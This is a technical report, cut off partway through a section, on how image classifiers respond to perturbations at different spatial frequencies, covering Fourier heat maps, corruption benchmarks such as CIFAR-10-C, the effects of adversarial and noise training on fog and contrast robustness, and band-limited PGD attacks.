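# Frequency-domain robustness of certified and adversarially trained image classifiers

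## What does it mean for an image classifier to be weak at one spatial frequency?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". It is robust to a change in the picture if its label stays correct under that change. Networks tend to be robust to some changes and not others. For example, one network keeps its accuracy under grainy sensor noise but loses much of it in fog, while another does the reverse. Much research has tried to explain these patterns using spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Spatial frequency is low for the smooth shading of a sky and high for the weave of a cloth or for noise that changes from pixel to pixel.

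A classifier is weak at a spatial frequency if a disturbance of fixed size containing only that frequency sharply raises the classifier's error rate.

### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of gratings, which are striped patterns whose brightness varies as a wave in one direction. Stanford University's online tutorial *Fourier Transform* gives a grating's frequency in cycles per image. A one-cycle grating goes from light to dark and back once over the full width of the image, and a sixteen-cycle grating does so sixteen times. Low-frequency gratings alone can represent smooth shading, but fine texture requires high-frequency ones.

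For each grating, the transform gives an amplitude, which is the strength of the stripes, and a phase, which is how far they are shifted sideways. The grating of zero frequency has no stripes and gives the mean brightness. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the transform of a digital image as an orthogonal change of basis, so the inverse transform returns the original pixels exactly. Plots of the transform usually put zero frequency in the centre, so distance from the centre gives the frequency and the angle gives the direction of the wave. The plot is symmetric about its centre because the points (i, j) and (−i, −j) describe the same stripes.

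Phase carries most of the information that makes a picture recognisable, which Sun, Mehra and colleagues treat as widely accepted in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*. Amplitude describes how the picture's energy is divided between coarse and fine detail. An experiment in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) separates the two by giving pictures of lace the Fourier amplitudes of pictures of cotton. The two classes then have the same energy at every frequency, so a network that still tells them apart must be using phase. Nearly all statements about the "frequency" of a corruption concern only amplitude, but two disturbances with the same amplitudes can look nothing alike.

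The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, is closely related to the Fourier transform but uses only cosine waves, so each coefficient is a single real number with no separate phase.

### Why "high-frequency" is a relative term

Photographs have more energy in low-frequency gratings than in high-frequency ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs of scenery in England and Greece and found that amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency. Power, the square of amplitude, therefore fell as 1/f². (The exponent 2 belongs to power, not to amplitude as Sun and colleagues state.) Later measurements agree fairly well. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) finds a slope close to −2 for the power of random patches from a standard photograph collection,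 and according to *Pattern theory* the exponent varies from image to image but clusters around 2. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts a test in which the physicist Daniel Ruderman converted a set of grey-scale photographs to pure black and white. The law still held, and the fitted parameter η, which describes it, changed only from 0.19 to 0.20. Field names a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions to the law.

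A 1/f² law has a neat consequence. The gratings between frequency f and frequency 2f fill a ring of the Fourier plot whose area grows as f², while the power of each grating falls as 1/f². The two effects cancel:

∫ from f to 2f of (k/s²) · 2πs ds = 2πk · ln 2

Each octave, or doubling of frequency, holds about the same total energy. In an image 32 pixels wide, the octaves are 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 16 cycles per image width. The three lowest octaves together hold about three quarters of the energy in about a quarter of the area of the frequency plane.

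Gaussian pixel noise adds an independent draw from a bell curve to each pixel, which gives it a flat spectrum, with the same expected power at every grating. Each octave therefore holds four times the noise energy of the octave below it, because its ring in the frequency plane is four times as large. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, and only 49 lie within four cycles of the centre, so less than 5% of the noise energy is at those low frequencies. The photograph's power at sixteen cycles is about 1/256 of its power at one cycle. As the noise gets stronger, it therefore obscures fine texture long before it noticeably changes the shading.

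*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which much of the later work builds on, uses "high" and "low" frequency only relative to the spectrum of natural images, and the rest of this report does the same. Gaussian noise favours no frequency, but it counts as "high-frequency" in this sense because natural images have most of their power at low frequencies.

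### Random and chosen disturbances

The image x is a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ is the change to it. The size of δ can be measured by its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), or by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Many experiments limit the change in each value to 8/255, which still allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

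The ℓ2 norm is convenient for work on frequency because, unlike the ℓ∞ norm, it is preserved by a suitably scaled Fourier transform (Parseval's theorem). Perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm therefore have the same total energy, whether that energy is in one broad wave or in fine noise scattered over the pixels.

The size of a disturbance alone is a poor guide to its effect, which depends heavily on whether someone chose the disturbance to cause an error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to make the network misclassify an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. An adversarial example is an input of this kind, nearly identical to a correctly classified image but built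 to produce a wrong answer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect using a linear classifier, which scores an image x by the weighted sum w·x. Adding a disturbance δ changes the score by w·δ. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the most damaging disturbance moves each value by exactly ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight m, this shifts the score by εmn. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is only about εm√n. With 3,072 values, the chosen disturbance therefore shifts the score about 55 times as much as the random one, although both have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

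Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. Networks they trained on handwritten digits with random noise added to every pixel misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about the same as a network trained without noise (89%). Training on adversarial examples reduced this to 18%.

Adversarial training turns that remedy into a general method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

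min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, y the true label, L the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), E the average over the data, and S the set of perturbations the attacker can use, typically all δ whose ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm stays below some ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent, which starts from a point near the image and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, moving the result back into S if it falls outside. A network whose loss was small for every δ in S would be safe from every attack in S, but this guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside S. Fog, for example, changes most pixels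 by a large amount, which puts it well outside the sets in common use.

Weather and sensor noise also call for another way of keeping score. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish average-case from worst-case robustness. For a classifier f and a family C of corruptions c, the average-case quantity is the expected accuracy on corrupted images:

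E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

The worst-case quantity counts an image only if no small change at all can spoil it:

P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ < b )

(Hendrycks and Dietterich place a minimum over δ outside the probability. The version here lets the attacker pick a new δ for each image, as attackers in practice do.) A good score on the first quantity is little evidence of a good score on the second. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Testing with attacks only estimates the second quantity, because a better attack may exist. Randomised smoothing, in the form given in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), instead proves a safe distance around each image for a classifier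 that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image.

### The corruption benchmarks

To estimate the average-case quantity, Hendrycks and Dietterich degraded the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, each contain 15 common corruptions at five severities. Some imitate damage with a physical cause, such as shot noise from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise from bit errors, and glass blur from frosted windows. Others, such as pixelation and JPEG compression, come from image processing. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of these corruptions because the datasets are meant to test how well a classifier handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

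They grouped the corruptions by origin into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Sun and colleagues regrouped the same 15 by frequency. For each corruption, they took the difference between the corrupted and clean images, averaged its Fourier amplitudes over the validation images, and grouped the corruptions whose plots looked similar.

| Group | Corruptions | Typical effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
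| High-frequency | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | adds grain or blocky artefacts |
| Mid-frequency | defocus blur, glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur, elastic transformation | smears or bends edges |
| Low-frequency | brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow | shifts or veils the shading |

Sun and colleagues did this sorting by eye and call the categories rough. Yin and colleagues had earlier passed C(x) − x, the difference between the corrupted and original images, through a high-pass filter H and measured the fraction of its energy that remained, ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖². This fraction is high for noise and low for fog. On a 32 × 32 image, the filter keeps a block of 27 × 27 coefficients around the highest frequency, about 71% of the total, and removes only the gratings with fewer than three cycles across or down the picture.

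A corruption labelled "low-frequency" can also weaken fine detail. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the mean by the same factor, which weakens coarse and fine patterns in the same proportion. The difference image then has the same spectrum as the photograph, up to scale, and the corruption is labelled low-frequency only because photographs are mostly low-frequency. A classifier that fails at low contrast may well be failing because the texture has become too faint.

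The high–low gap is a classifier's robustness on the high-frequency corruptions minus its robustness on the low-frequency ones. The gap is negative for a naturally trained classifier, meaning one trained only on clean images with the usual flips and crops. Yin and colleagues tested such a classifier on a version of CIFAR-10-C with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. It classified 96% of clean images correctly. Averaging their figures gives an accuracy of about 69% on the high-frequency corruptions and 88% on the low-frequency ones, a gap of −19 percentage points.

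### The Fourier heat map

Each of the 15 corruptions mixes many frequencies, so accuracy on them is a blunt instrument for locating a weakness. Yin and colleagues therefore went through the frequencies one at a time. Their procedure starts from a single coordinate (i, j) in the Fourier plot and builds the picture U(i,j) that contains only the grating at that point. Formally, U(i,j) is a real-valued matrix whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at (i, j) and its mirror point, scaled so that its ℓ2 norm equals 1. The next step adds this grating to a test image x:

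x̃ = x + r · v · U(i,j)

Here v sets the norm of the perturbation, and r is randomly +1 or −1. In a colour image, the red, green and blue channels are perturbed independently. The classifier then labels x̃, and its error rate over many test images sets the colour of cell (i, j). Repeating this for every cell produces the Fourier heat map, with the lowest-frequency gratings in the centre and the highest-frequency ones at the edges. For a 32 × 32 image, the map has 1,024 cells but only 514 distinct gratings, because of the mirror symmetry.

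Yin and colleagues set the wave's norm, v, to 4 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and to 15.7 for the full ImageNet validation set. In a single 32 × 32 channel, a wave of norm 4 has an amplitude of about 0.18 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, enough to produce plainly visible stripes. On both datasets, the naturally trained classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.

Some of that pattern follows from holding the norm fixed. A photograph has about 200 times more power at one cycle than at sixteen, so a wave of norm 4 changes the shading modestly but the texture hugely. The heat map compares disturbances of equal energy, even though their size relative to the image's existing content varies with frequency.

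The method has become a standard tool. Sun and colleagues keep the construction but record the average certified radius in each cell instead of the error. *FastDINOv2* (2025) applies the heat map to a network that learns visual features without labels, and finds that a new training schedule lowers error at low-to-mid frequencies but raises it at mid-to-high ones. Summary figures from the map need some care. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) calls a CIFAR-10 frequency "low" if |i| + |j| ≤ 8 and "high" otherwise, and also averages over the entire map. Only 145 of the 1,024 cells are low by that rule, so the overall average mostly reflects the high frequencies.

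The map also leaves much untested. It applies one grating at a time, whereas fog or snow combines hundreds, and a network that tolerates each grating alone may still fail on the sum. It also uses only one norm, and a frequency that is harmless at norm 2 may be very harmful at norm 4. (*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) rates norm 4 as about as visually disruptive as the highest severity in the CIFAR benchmarks.) The random sign matters too. A wave with the same sign in all three colour channels looks grey instead of coloured, and *Fourier-Based Augmentations* found that grey waves tend to do more damage at high frequencies, while waves with random signs do more at middle and low ones. One classifier in that study looked fairly robust under random signs, but grey high-frequency waves of only norm 2 raised its error to 80%.

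The most serious limit is that the disturbance isn't tailored to each image, whereas an attacker would adjust the phase, sign and mixture of gratings to suit the image. The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests how much difference that can make. A low error rate in a cell is therefore evidence about the average case only. Yin and colleagues expected that a deliberate search among low frequencies would easily find errors in a naturally trained classifier, and band-limited attacks perform this kind of search.

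Other researchers remove frequencies instead of adding them. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes work that filters out single frequencies and records the change in accuracy, and work that measures how far an image must move along each direction of the discrete cosine transform before its label changes. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses both removal and adversarial noise, and holds the root-mean-square distortion constant across all bands so the results are comparable. Removing a frequency and adding a wave can give different results because removal tests whether the classifier needs that frequency, while addition tests whether the frequency can disturb it.

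### What the two ends of the spectrum contain

To investigate why a network responds to detail that people barely notice, Yin and colleagues trained and tested models on ImageNet images from which a filter had removed most of the spectrum. A low-pass filter sets to zero every Fourier coefficient outside a central square of low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps only a block of the highest ones. Severe low-pass filtering reduced the photographs to simple globs of colour, yet models still exceeded 30% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. Models exceeded 50% under severe high-pass filtering, even though the remaining detail was nearly invisible to people and the pixel values had to be rescaled to show it in print.

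Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain real information about the label. Training rewards a network for accuracy on clean images and does not discourage it from using features that a little noise can wipe out. This seems to be the simplest explanation of why ordinary classifiers are fragile at high frequencies. The experiment does not quite establish it, because each model had seen only filtered images and had nothing else to learn from. An ordinary network has the whole spectrum available and might not rely on the faint detail. The heat map supports the view that it does, but does not prove it, because a network may react to a frequency that it does not need.

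Accuracy also fell much faster when the filter removed low frequencies than when it removed high ones. Yin and colleagues interpret this as reflecting a property of photographs, which have most of their power at low frequencies. In their view, a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with only a modest loss of accuracy, but it can hardly classify images without low ones.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports a related experiment on STL10, a smaller collection of images. It splits each image at a cut-off frequency of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trains one network on the low frequencies and another on the high frequencies. Both reached high accuracy on the training images, but the high-frequency network generalised poorly to new images, while the low-frequency network did better and was more robust. A difference in set-up probably helps explain the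 contrast with the 50% on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues left the missing band empty, whereas this experiment filled it from other, randomly chosen training images, so the high-frequency network had to pick out faint texture against the shading of an unrelated picture. STL10 also has far fewer labelled images to learn from. High-frequency detail may be quite informative on its own but much less so when other content competes with it, as usually happens outside the laboratory.

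## What does adversarial training do to robustness against noise, blur and weather?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier much more accurate under noise and often more accurate under blur, but less accurate in fog and at low contrast. Gaussian augmentation, which adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of the training images, has much the same effects. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues reported this pattern in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), and Yin and colleagues used Fourier heat maps to look for its cause.

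### Three classifiers, one set of corruptions

Yin and colleagues compared a naturally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained with Gaussian noise augmentation and one trained adversarially. The standard deviation of the Gaussian noise varied at random between 0 and 0.1 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. Unlike the natural classifier, the other two handle most high-frequency waves well in the heat-map test. However, the patch of low error at the centre of their maps is smaller, so they are weaker than the natural classifier at the lowest frequencies.

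A second test used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. For each colour channel, the researchers drew Gaussian noise, filtered it and rescaled the result to norm 8, which in a 32 × 32 channel is a root-mean-square change of 0.25 per pixel. One filter kept only the mean brightness and waves of at most one cycle in each direction. The natural classifier had less than half the error rate of either of the others on that noise, but it did far worse than both on high-frequency noise.

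The corruption benchmark gives a similar picture. These are some of the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities:

| Test images | Natural | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 85 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 |
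| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 |

The high–low gap, −19 percentage points for the natural classifier, is about +12 with Gaussian augmentation and +1 with adversarial training.

The adversarially trained classifier is already 9 points less accurate than the natural one on clean images, which accounts for part of each loss. Relative to its own clean accuracy, the natural classifier loses 6 points in fog, the Gaussian-augmented one 22 and the adversarially trained one 15, so both kinds of training make fog more harmful. With reduced contrast, they lose 14, 37 and 10 points respectively. By this measure the adversarially trained classifier handles low contrast slightly better than the natural one, and its lower score in the table comes entirely from its lower clean accuracy.

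Yin and colleagues also quote a much larger effect from Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training cut accuracy at the most severe contrast level from 85.66% to 55.29%. The natural classifier in the table averages only 82% over all five levels, so the 85.66% figure can hardly be its accuracy at the most severe one. The contrast result for adversarial training therefore needs support from other experiments.

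Whether adversarial training helps on average depends on the metric. Mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions rises from 77% to 81%. But the mean corruption error, which divides a classifier's error on each corruption by the natural classifier's error and averages the ratios, worsens from 100 to 108. Dividing by the natural classifier's error gives heavy weight to losses on corruptions that the natural classifier handled well. Fog error, for example, rises from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7.

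### How learning to ignore noise could hurt in fog

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by arguing that the training teaches a network to ignore fine detail. A photograph's power falls roughly as 1/f², so Gaussian noise obscures its fine detail but barely affects its shading. A network trained on noisy images therefore makes fewer mistakes if it ignores the fine detail. It must then recognise objects mainly from low frequencies, the ones that fog and contrast loss change most.

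The best linear filter for recovering a signal from noise gives an idea of how strong this incentive is. It multiplies each frequency by S/(S + N), where S is the signal's power and N is the noise's power at that frequency. Suppose a photograph and the noise have equal power at four cycles per image. At one cycle, the photograph has 16 times the noise's power, so the filter keeps 16/17 of the amplitude, or 94%. At sixteen cycles, the photograph has a sixteenth of the noise's power, so the filter keeps 1/17, or 6%. Training on noisy images likewise pushes a classifier to rely less on high frequencies, although a classifier isn't a denoising filter.

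Adversarial training uses attacks instead of noise. Attacks on a naturally trained network also spread their energy fairly evenly across frequencies, so the same argument applies, at least early in training.

### Filtering the input directly

If this explanation is right, filtering out high frequencies should reduce accuracy in fog and at low contrast even without noise in training. Yin and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 network behind a fixed low-pass filter that kept waves of up to seven cycles in each direction. Its accuracy on clean images was 92%, 4 points below the natural classifier's, but it lost 8 points in fog and 13 at low contrast. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% under glass blur and from 73% to 92% under pixelation.

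The filter helped much less against noise. It raised shot-noise accuracy by 7 points, compared with 25 for Gaussian augmentation. About a fifth of the energy of pixel noise lies in the band that the filter kept, and a network that has never trained on noise has not learned to classify images despite the remaining noise. Ignoring high frequencies therefore seems to explain only some of the robustness gained from noise training.

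A high-pass filter should do the opposite, and on ImageNet it did. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% in fog and from 44% to 49% at low contrast, while it fell by 1 point on clean images and by 5 under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 the high-pass network lost accuracy on every corruption, but it lost 14 points for shot noise and only 2 for fog. The ImageNet result is probably the best evidence for the explanation, though some of the gain may come from the filter deleting part of the haze before the image reaches the network. As the paper defines it, this filter removes the mean brightness and all purely horizontal or vertical stripes.

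### Where the spectrum predicts poorly

Yin and colleagues plotted each corruption's change in accuracy, relative to the natural classifier, against the share of the corruption's energy at high frequencies. The fitted line slopes upwards for Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter, so corruptions with more high-frequency energy tend to show larger gains.

Brightness and snow don't fit this account well. Both count as low-frequency corruptions, but Gaussian augmentation lowers accuracy no more on brightened images than on clean ones, and it improves accuracy on snowy images by 3 points. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 8 points on brightened images and 2 points on snowy ones, compared with 9 points on clean images. Of the four low-frequency corruptions in this comparison, only fog and contrast loss show a larger drop in accuracy than clean images.

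Fog and low contrast both weaken the differences between light and dark that outline an object, while a uniform shift in brightness leaves most of them intact. A network that has learned to treat faint patterns as noise might therefore fail on washed-out images, whatever the patterns' frequency. Faintness is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the network with the low-pass filter never trained on noise and still lost accuracy at low contrast. Frequency isn't the full explanation either, because training on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog made a classifier less accurate on foggy images. Yin and colleagues consider the link between frequency and robustness strongest for high-frequency corruptions.

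### The size of the training attack

The comparison so far includes only one adversarially trained classifier, and its result depends heavily on the size of the attacks used in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varied the maximum attack size, or radius ε, for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. With ℓ∞ attacks at the usual radius of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% from natural training. With a radius of 1/255, it was 82.7%. They point out that earlier studies used publicly available robust models without adjusting the radius, which helps explain why researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions.

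Their results for ℓ2 attacks give accuracy on each corruption separately. Averaged within the three frequency groups, in per cent, they are:

| ℓ2 radius ε | High | Mid | Low | High–low gap (points) | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural) | 62.9 | 76.7 | 84.3 | −21.4 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.05 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 82.8 | −2.2 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.1 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 81.3 | +3.7 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
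| 0.5 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 71.7 | +12.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 79.1 | 77.1 | 64.7 | +14.4 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

(The paper gives two figures for the natural network in snow, 82.8% and 84.7%. The table uses the first, which agrees better with the printed averages.)

Fog and contrast accuracy fall with each increase in radius, starting from the smallest tested, 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the best radius for average accuracy, clean accuracy is only 1.5 points below natural training, but fog accuracy is 11 points lower and contrast accuracy 13. The drop in clean accuracy is too small to explain these losses, so the harm at low contrast, which was doubtful in the earlier comparison, is clear here. The other low-frequency corruptions again behave differently. At the same radius, accuracy rises by 6 points on frost and about 4 on snow, and falls by 1 on brightened images.

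The usual grouping of corruptions by origin can hide these losses. Contrast is in the "digital" group with JPEG compression and pixelation, which both improve by more than 10 points, so the group's average rises. Kireev and colleagues report that adversarial training improves all four groups, but averaging their individual figures for the weather corruptions (snow, frost, fog and brightness) shows a slight drop, from 86.3% to 85.8%.

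It may seem odd that training against changes of norm 0.1 helps with corruptions whose norms are at least ten times larger. A flat decision boundary shows how this can happen for noise. If the boundary lies at distance m from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel pushes the image across it with probability

P(error) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The norm of the noise is about σ√n, for n pixel values. With n = 3,072 and m = σ = 0.1, the noise has a norm of 5.5, or 55 times the distance to the boundary, yet it causes an error only 16% of the time, because nearly all of it points in harmless directions. Fog is not spread over thousands of independent directions in this way. A haze of norm 5.5 could point largely towards the boundary and cross it easily. This geometry helps explain why adversarial training does more for noise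 than for fog, without any appeal to frequency. It doesn't explain why accuracy in fog gets worse.

Some of the harm also seems to depend on how the noise is added during training. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of one fixed strength to every training image, the network did best on noise close to that strength and worse on weaker noise, which they call σ-overfitting. Leaving half of the images clean and retuning the noise level raised accuracy from 72% to 79% in fog and from 58% to 66% at low contrast, and also improved noise robustness. Accuracy in fog and at low contrast was still about 10 points below that of natural training.

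AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that also trains on clean images, did better in fog. It normalises the network's internal signals separately for clean and attacked images, and uses only the clean-image normalisation at test time. Its accuracy was 88.2% in fog, almost the same as natural training, and 77% under Gaussian noise, compared with 47% for natural training. At low contrast it still lost 8 points. Adversarial training can therefore avoid a large loss of accuracy in fog, at least on CIFAR-10.

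On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the benefits were much smaller. The best ℓ2 radius raised average corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

### Do robust networks rely on low frequencies?

Yin and colleagues' explanation assumes that robust networks depend more on low frequencies than naturally trained ones do. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, tested this with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of a picture from another class. As the cut-off between the two rises, more of the hybrid comes from the first picture. The "reversal frequency" is the cut-off at which a network is equally likely to give either picture's label. The lower it is, the more the network relies on low frequencies.

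On CIFAR-10, the seven adversarially trained networks all had lower reversal frequencies than the natural ones, and so did two networks trained to resist common corruptions. This supports the assumption. But the two corruption-trained networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than the adversarially trained ones, which suggests that favouring low frequencies is not enough to predict a network's accuracy on corrupted images. When Li and colleagues put increasingly strong blurring filters in front of a network, its average corruption accuracy first rose and then fell, so a network can discard too much detail. On ImageNet, two adversarially trained networks favoured low frequencies and still did worse than a natural network on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues think this was probably because of the networks' poor accuracy on clean images. These comparisons average over all 15 corruptions, so they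 don't show whether a network's reversal frequency is related to its loss of accuracy in fog.

Measurements inside networks are consistent with this. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, found less high-frequency content in the internal feature maps of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 than in those of a naturally trained one. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* tested single units with small striped patches at ten spatial frequencies, and found that the frequency tuning of units was closer to that of neurons in macaque primary visual cortex in robust networks. Li and colleagues describe these robust networks as having a smaller share of units tuned to high frequencies.

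Bu and colleagues added a module that gives low-frequency features at least half of the weight at several points in the network. Combined with standard adversarial training, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks, from 47.4% to 49.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.9%. Emphasising low frequencies therefore appears to be a cause of robustness to attack, not just a correlate, though the effect here is small.

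### Does the trade-off persist in newer models?

The early experiments used convolutional networks, but later ones also include vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models of both kinds. Adversarial training was especially effective on transformers, but within any one architecture, gaining robustness to attacks still meant losing robustness to natural changes in the images. That result covers many kinds of natural change, so it does not show whether adversarial training still reduces robustness most for fog and contrast.

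The largest recent change is in the training data. Current methods add millions of pictures from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that a vision transformer trained adversarially with 50 million generated images classifies 94.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 71.3% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The paper's own method also trains the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features, and reaches 95.1% and 72.0%. The adversarially trained classifier of 2019 reached only 87% on clean images, and the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training accounted for part of its losses under every corruption. Newer methods have removed most of that drop, at least on CIFAR-10.

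It is much less certain whether the extra harm in fog and at low contrast has gone too. Huang and colleagues measure accuracy on clean and attacked images, not on corrupted ones. Some newer studies do include corruptions, but an average over them can hide a loss on fog or contrast. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), for example, reports a gain of 0.57 percentage points over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities. In Kireev and colleagues' figures, the average rises by 9 points while accuracy on the contrast corruption falls by 13.

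There is some indirect evidence that the imbalance remains. Huang and colleagues computed how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input at each frequency, for a convolutional network trained adversarially on a million generated images. The response was concentrated at low frequencies. Training the network to match a diffusion model's features reduced the response, most of all at low frequencies, so the weakness is probably not inevitable. But a small change tailored to an image is very different from fog, so only accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images can show whether the newer training methods have helped.

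## Do attacks restricted to low frequencies defeat adversarially trained classifiers?

Low-frequency attacks broke the leading ImageNet defences of 2017, but those defences were weak by later standards. On ImageNet, stronger adversarial training seems to improve robustness at both low and high frequencies, at least for small perturbations. The evidence comes from band-limited attacks, which are restricted to a chosen range of frequencies. A low-frequency attack alters the smooth shading of a picture, as fog does, but the attacker tailors it to the picture and the network, so it tests worst-case rather than average robustness at those frequencies.

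### Confining an attack to a band

Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) follows g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To confine the attack to a band, an evaluator transforms g into frequencies, sets the coefficients outside the band to zero and transforms the result back into pixels. After the step, the evaluator projects the perturbation back into the norm ball, the set of all perturbations no larger than ε. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, use the discrete cosine transform D and a mask M, which is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. Their steps of size α amount to:

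ℓ∞ step: α · sign( D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(g) ) )

ℓ2 step: α · D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(g) ) / ‖M ⊙ D(g)‖₂

Here ⊙ means multiplying coefficient by coefficient. Taking the sign in the ℓ∞ version changes every pixel value by the same amount, but it also moves some energy out of the band. For example, the sign of a cosine wave is a square wave, which has 8/π², or 81%, of its energy at the original frequency and the rest at higher odd multiples of it. The ℓ2 version only rescales the filtered gradient, so it stays inside the band unless the evaluator has to clip pixels to the valid brightness range.

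Masking the finished perturbation removes leaked high frequencies but can break the size limit. If the mask strips the higher frequencies from a square wave of amplitude ε, it leaves a cosine with a peak of 4ε/π, which is 27% over the limit. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, apply the limit before the mask in their formula, so some pixels may change by more than ε. A "low-frequency attack at 8/255" may therefore include some high frequencies or slightly exceed 8/255, depending on whether the limit or the mask is applied last.

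### The defences of 2017

By 2019, several researchers had found that smooth perturbations took fewer queries to find or fooled more networks. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested whether the advantage came from low frequencies in particular or from any reduction in the search space. It compared four masks that each kept the same number of cosine coefficients: the lowest-frequency, the middle, the highest, or a random selection. On images 299 pixels wide, the masks kept between 32 × 32 and 256 × 256 coefficients; 128 × 128 is 18.3% of the total.

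Sharma and colleagues used a form of PGD with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous steps' direction. The attack had won the attack track of a NeurIPS 2017 competition. They ran it on 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 when any wrong label counted as success and 32/255 when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label.

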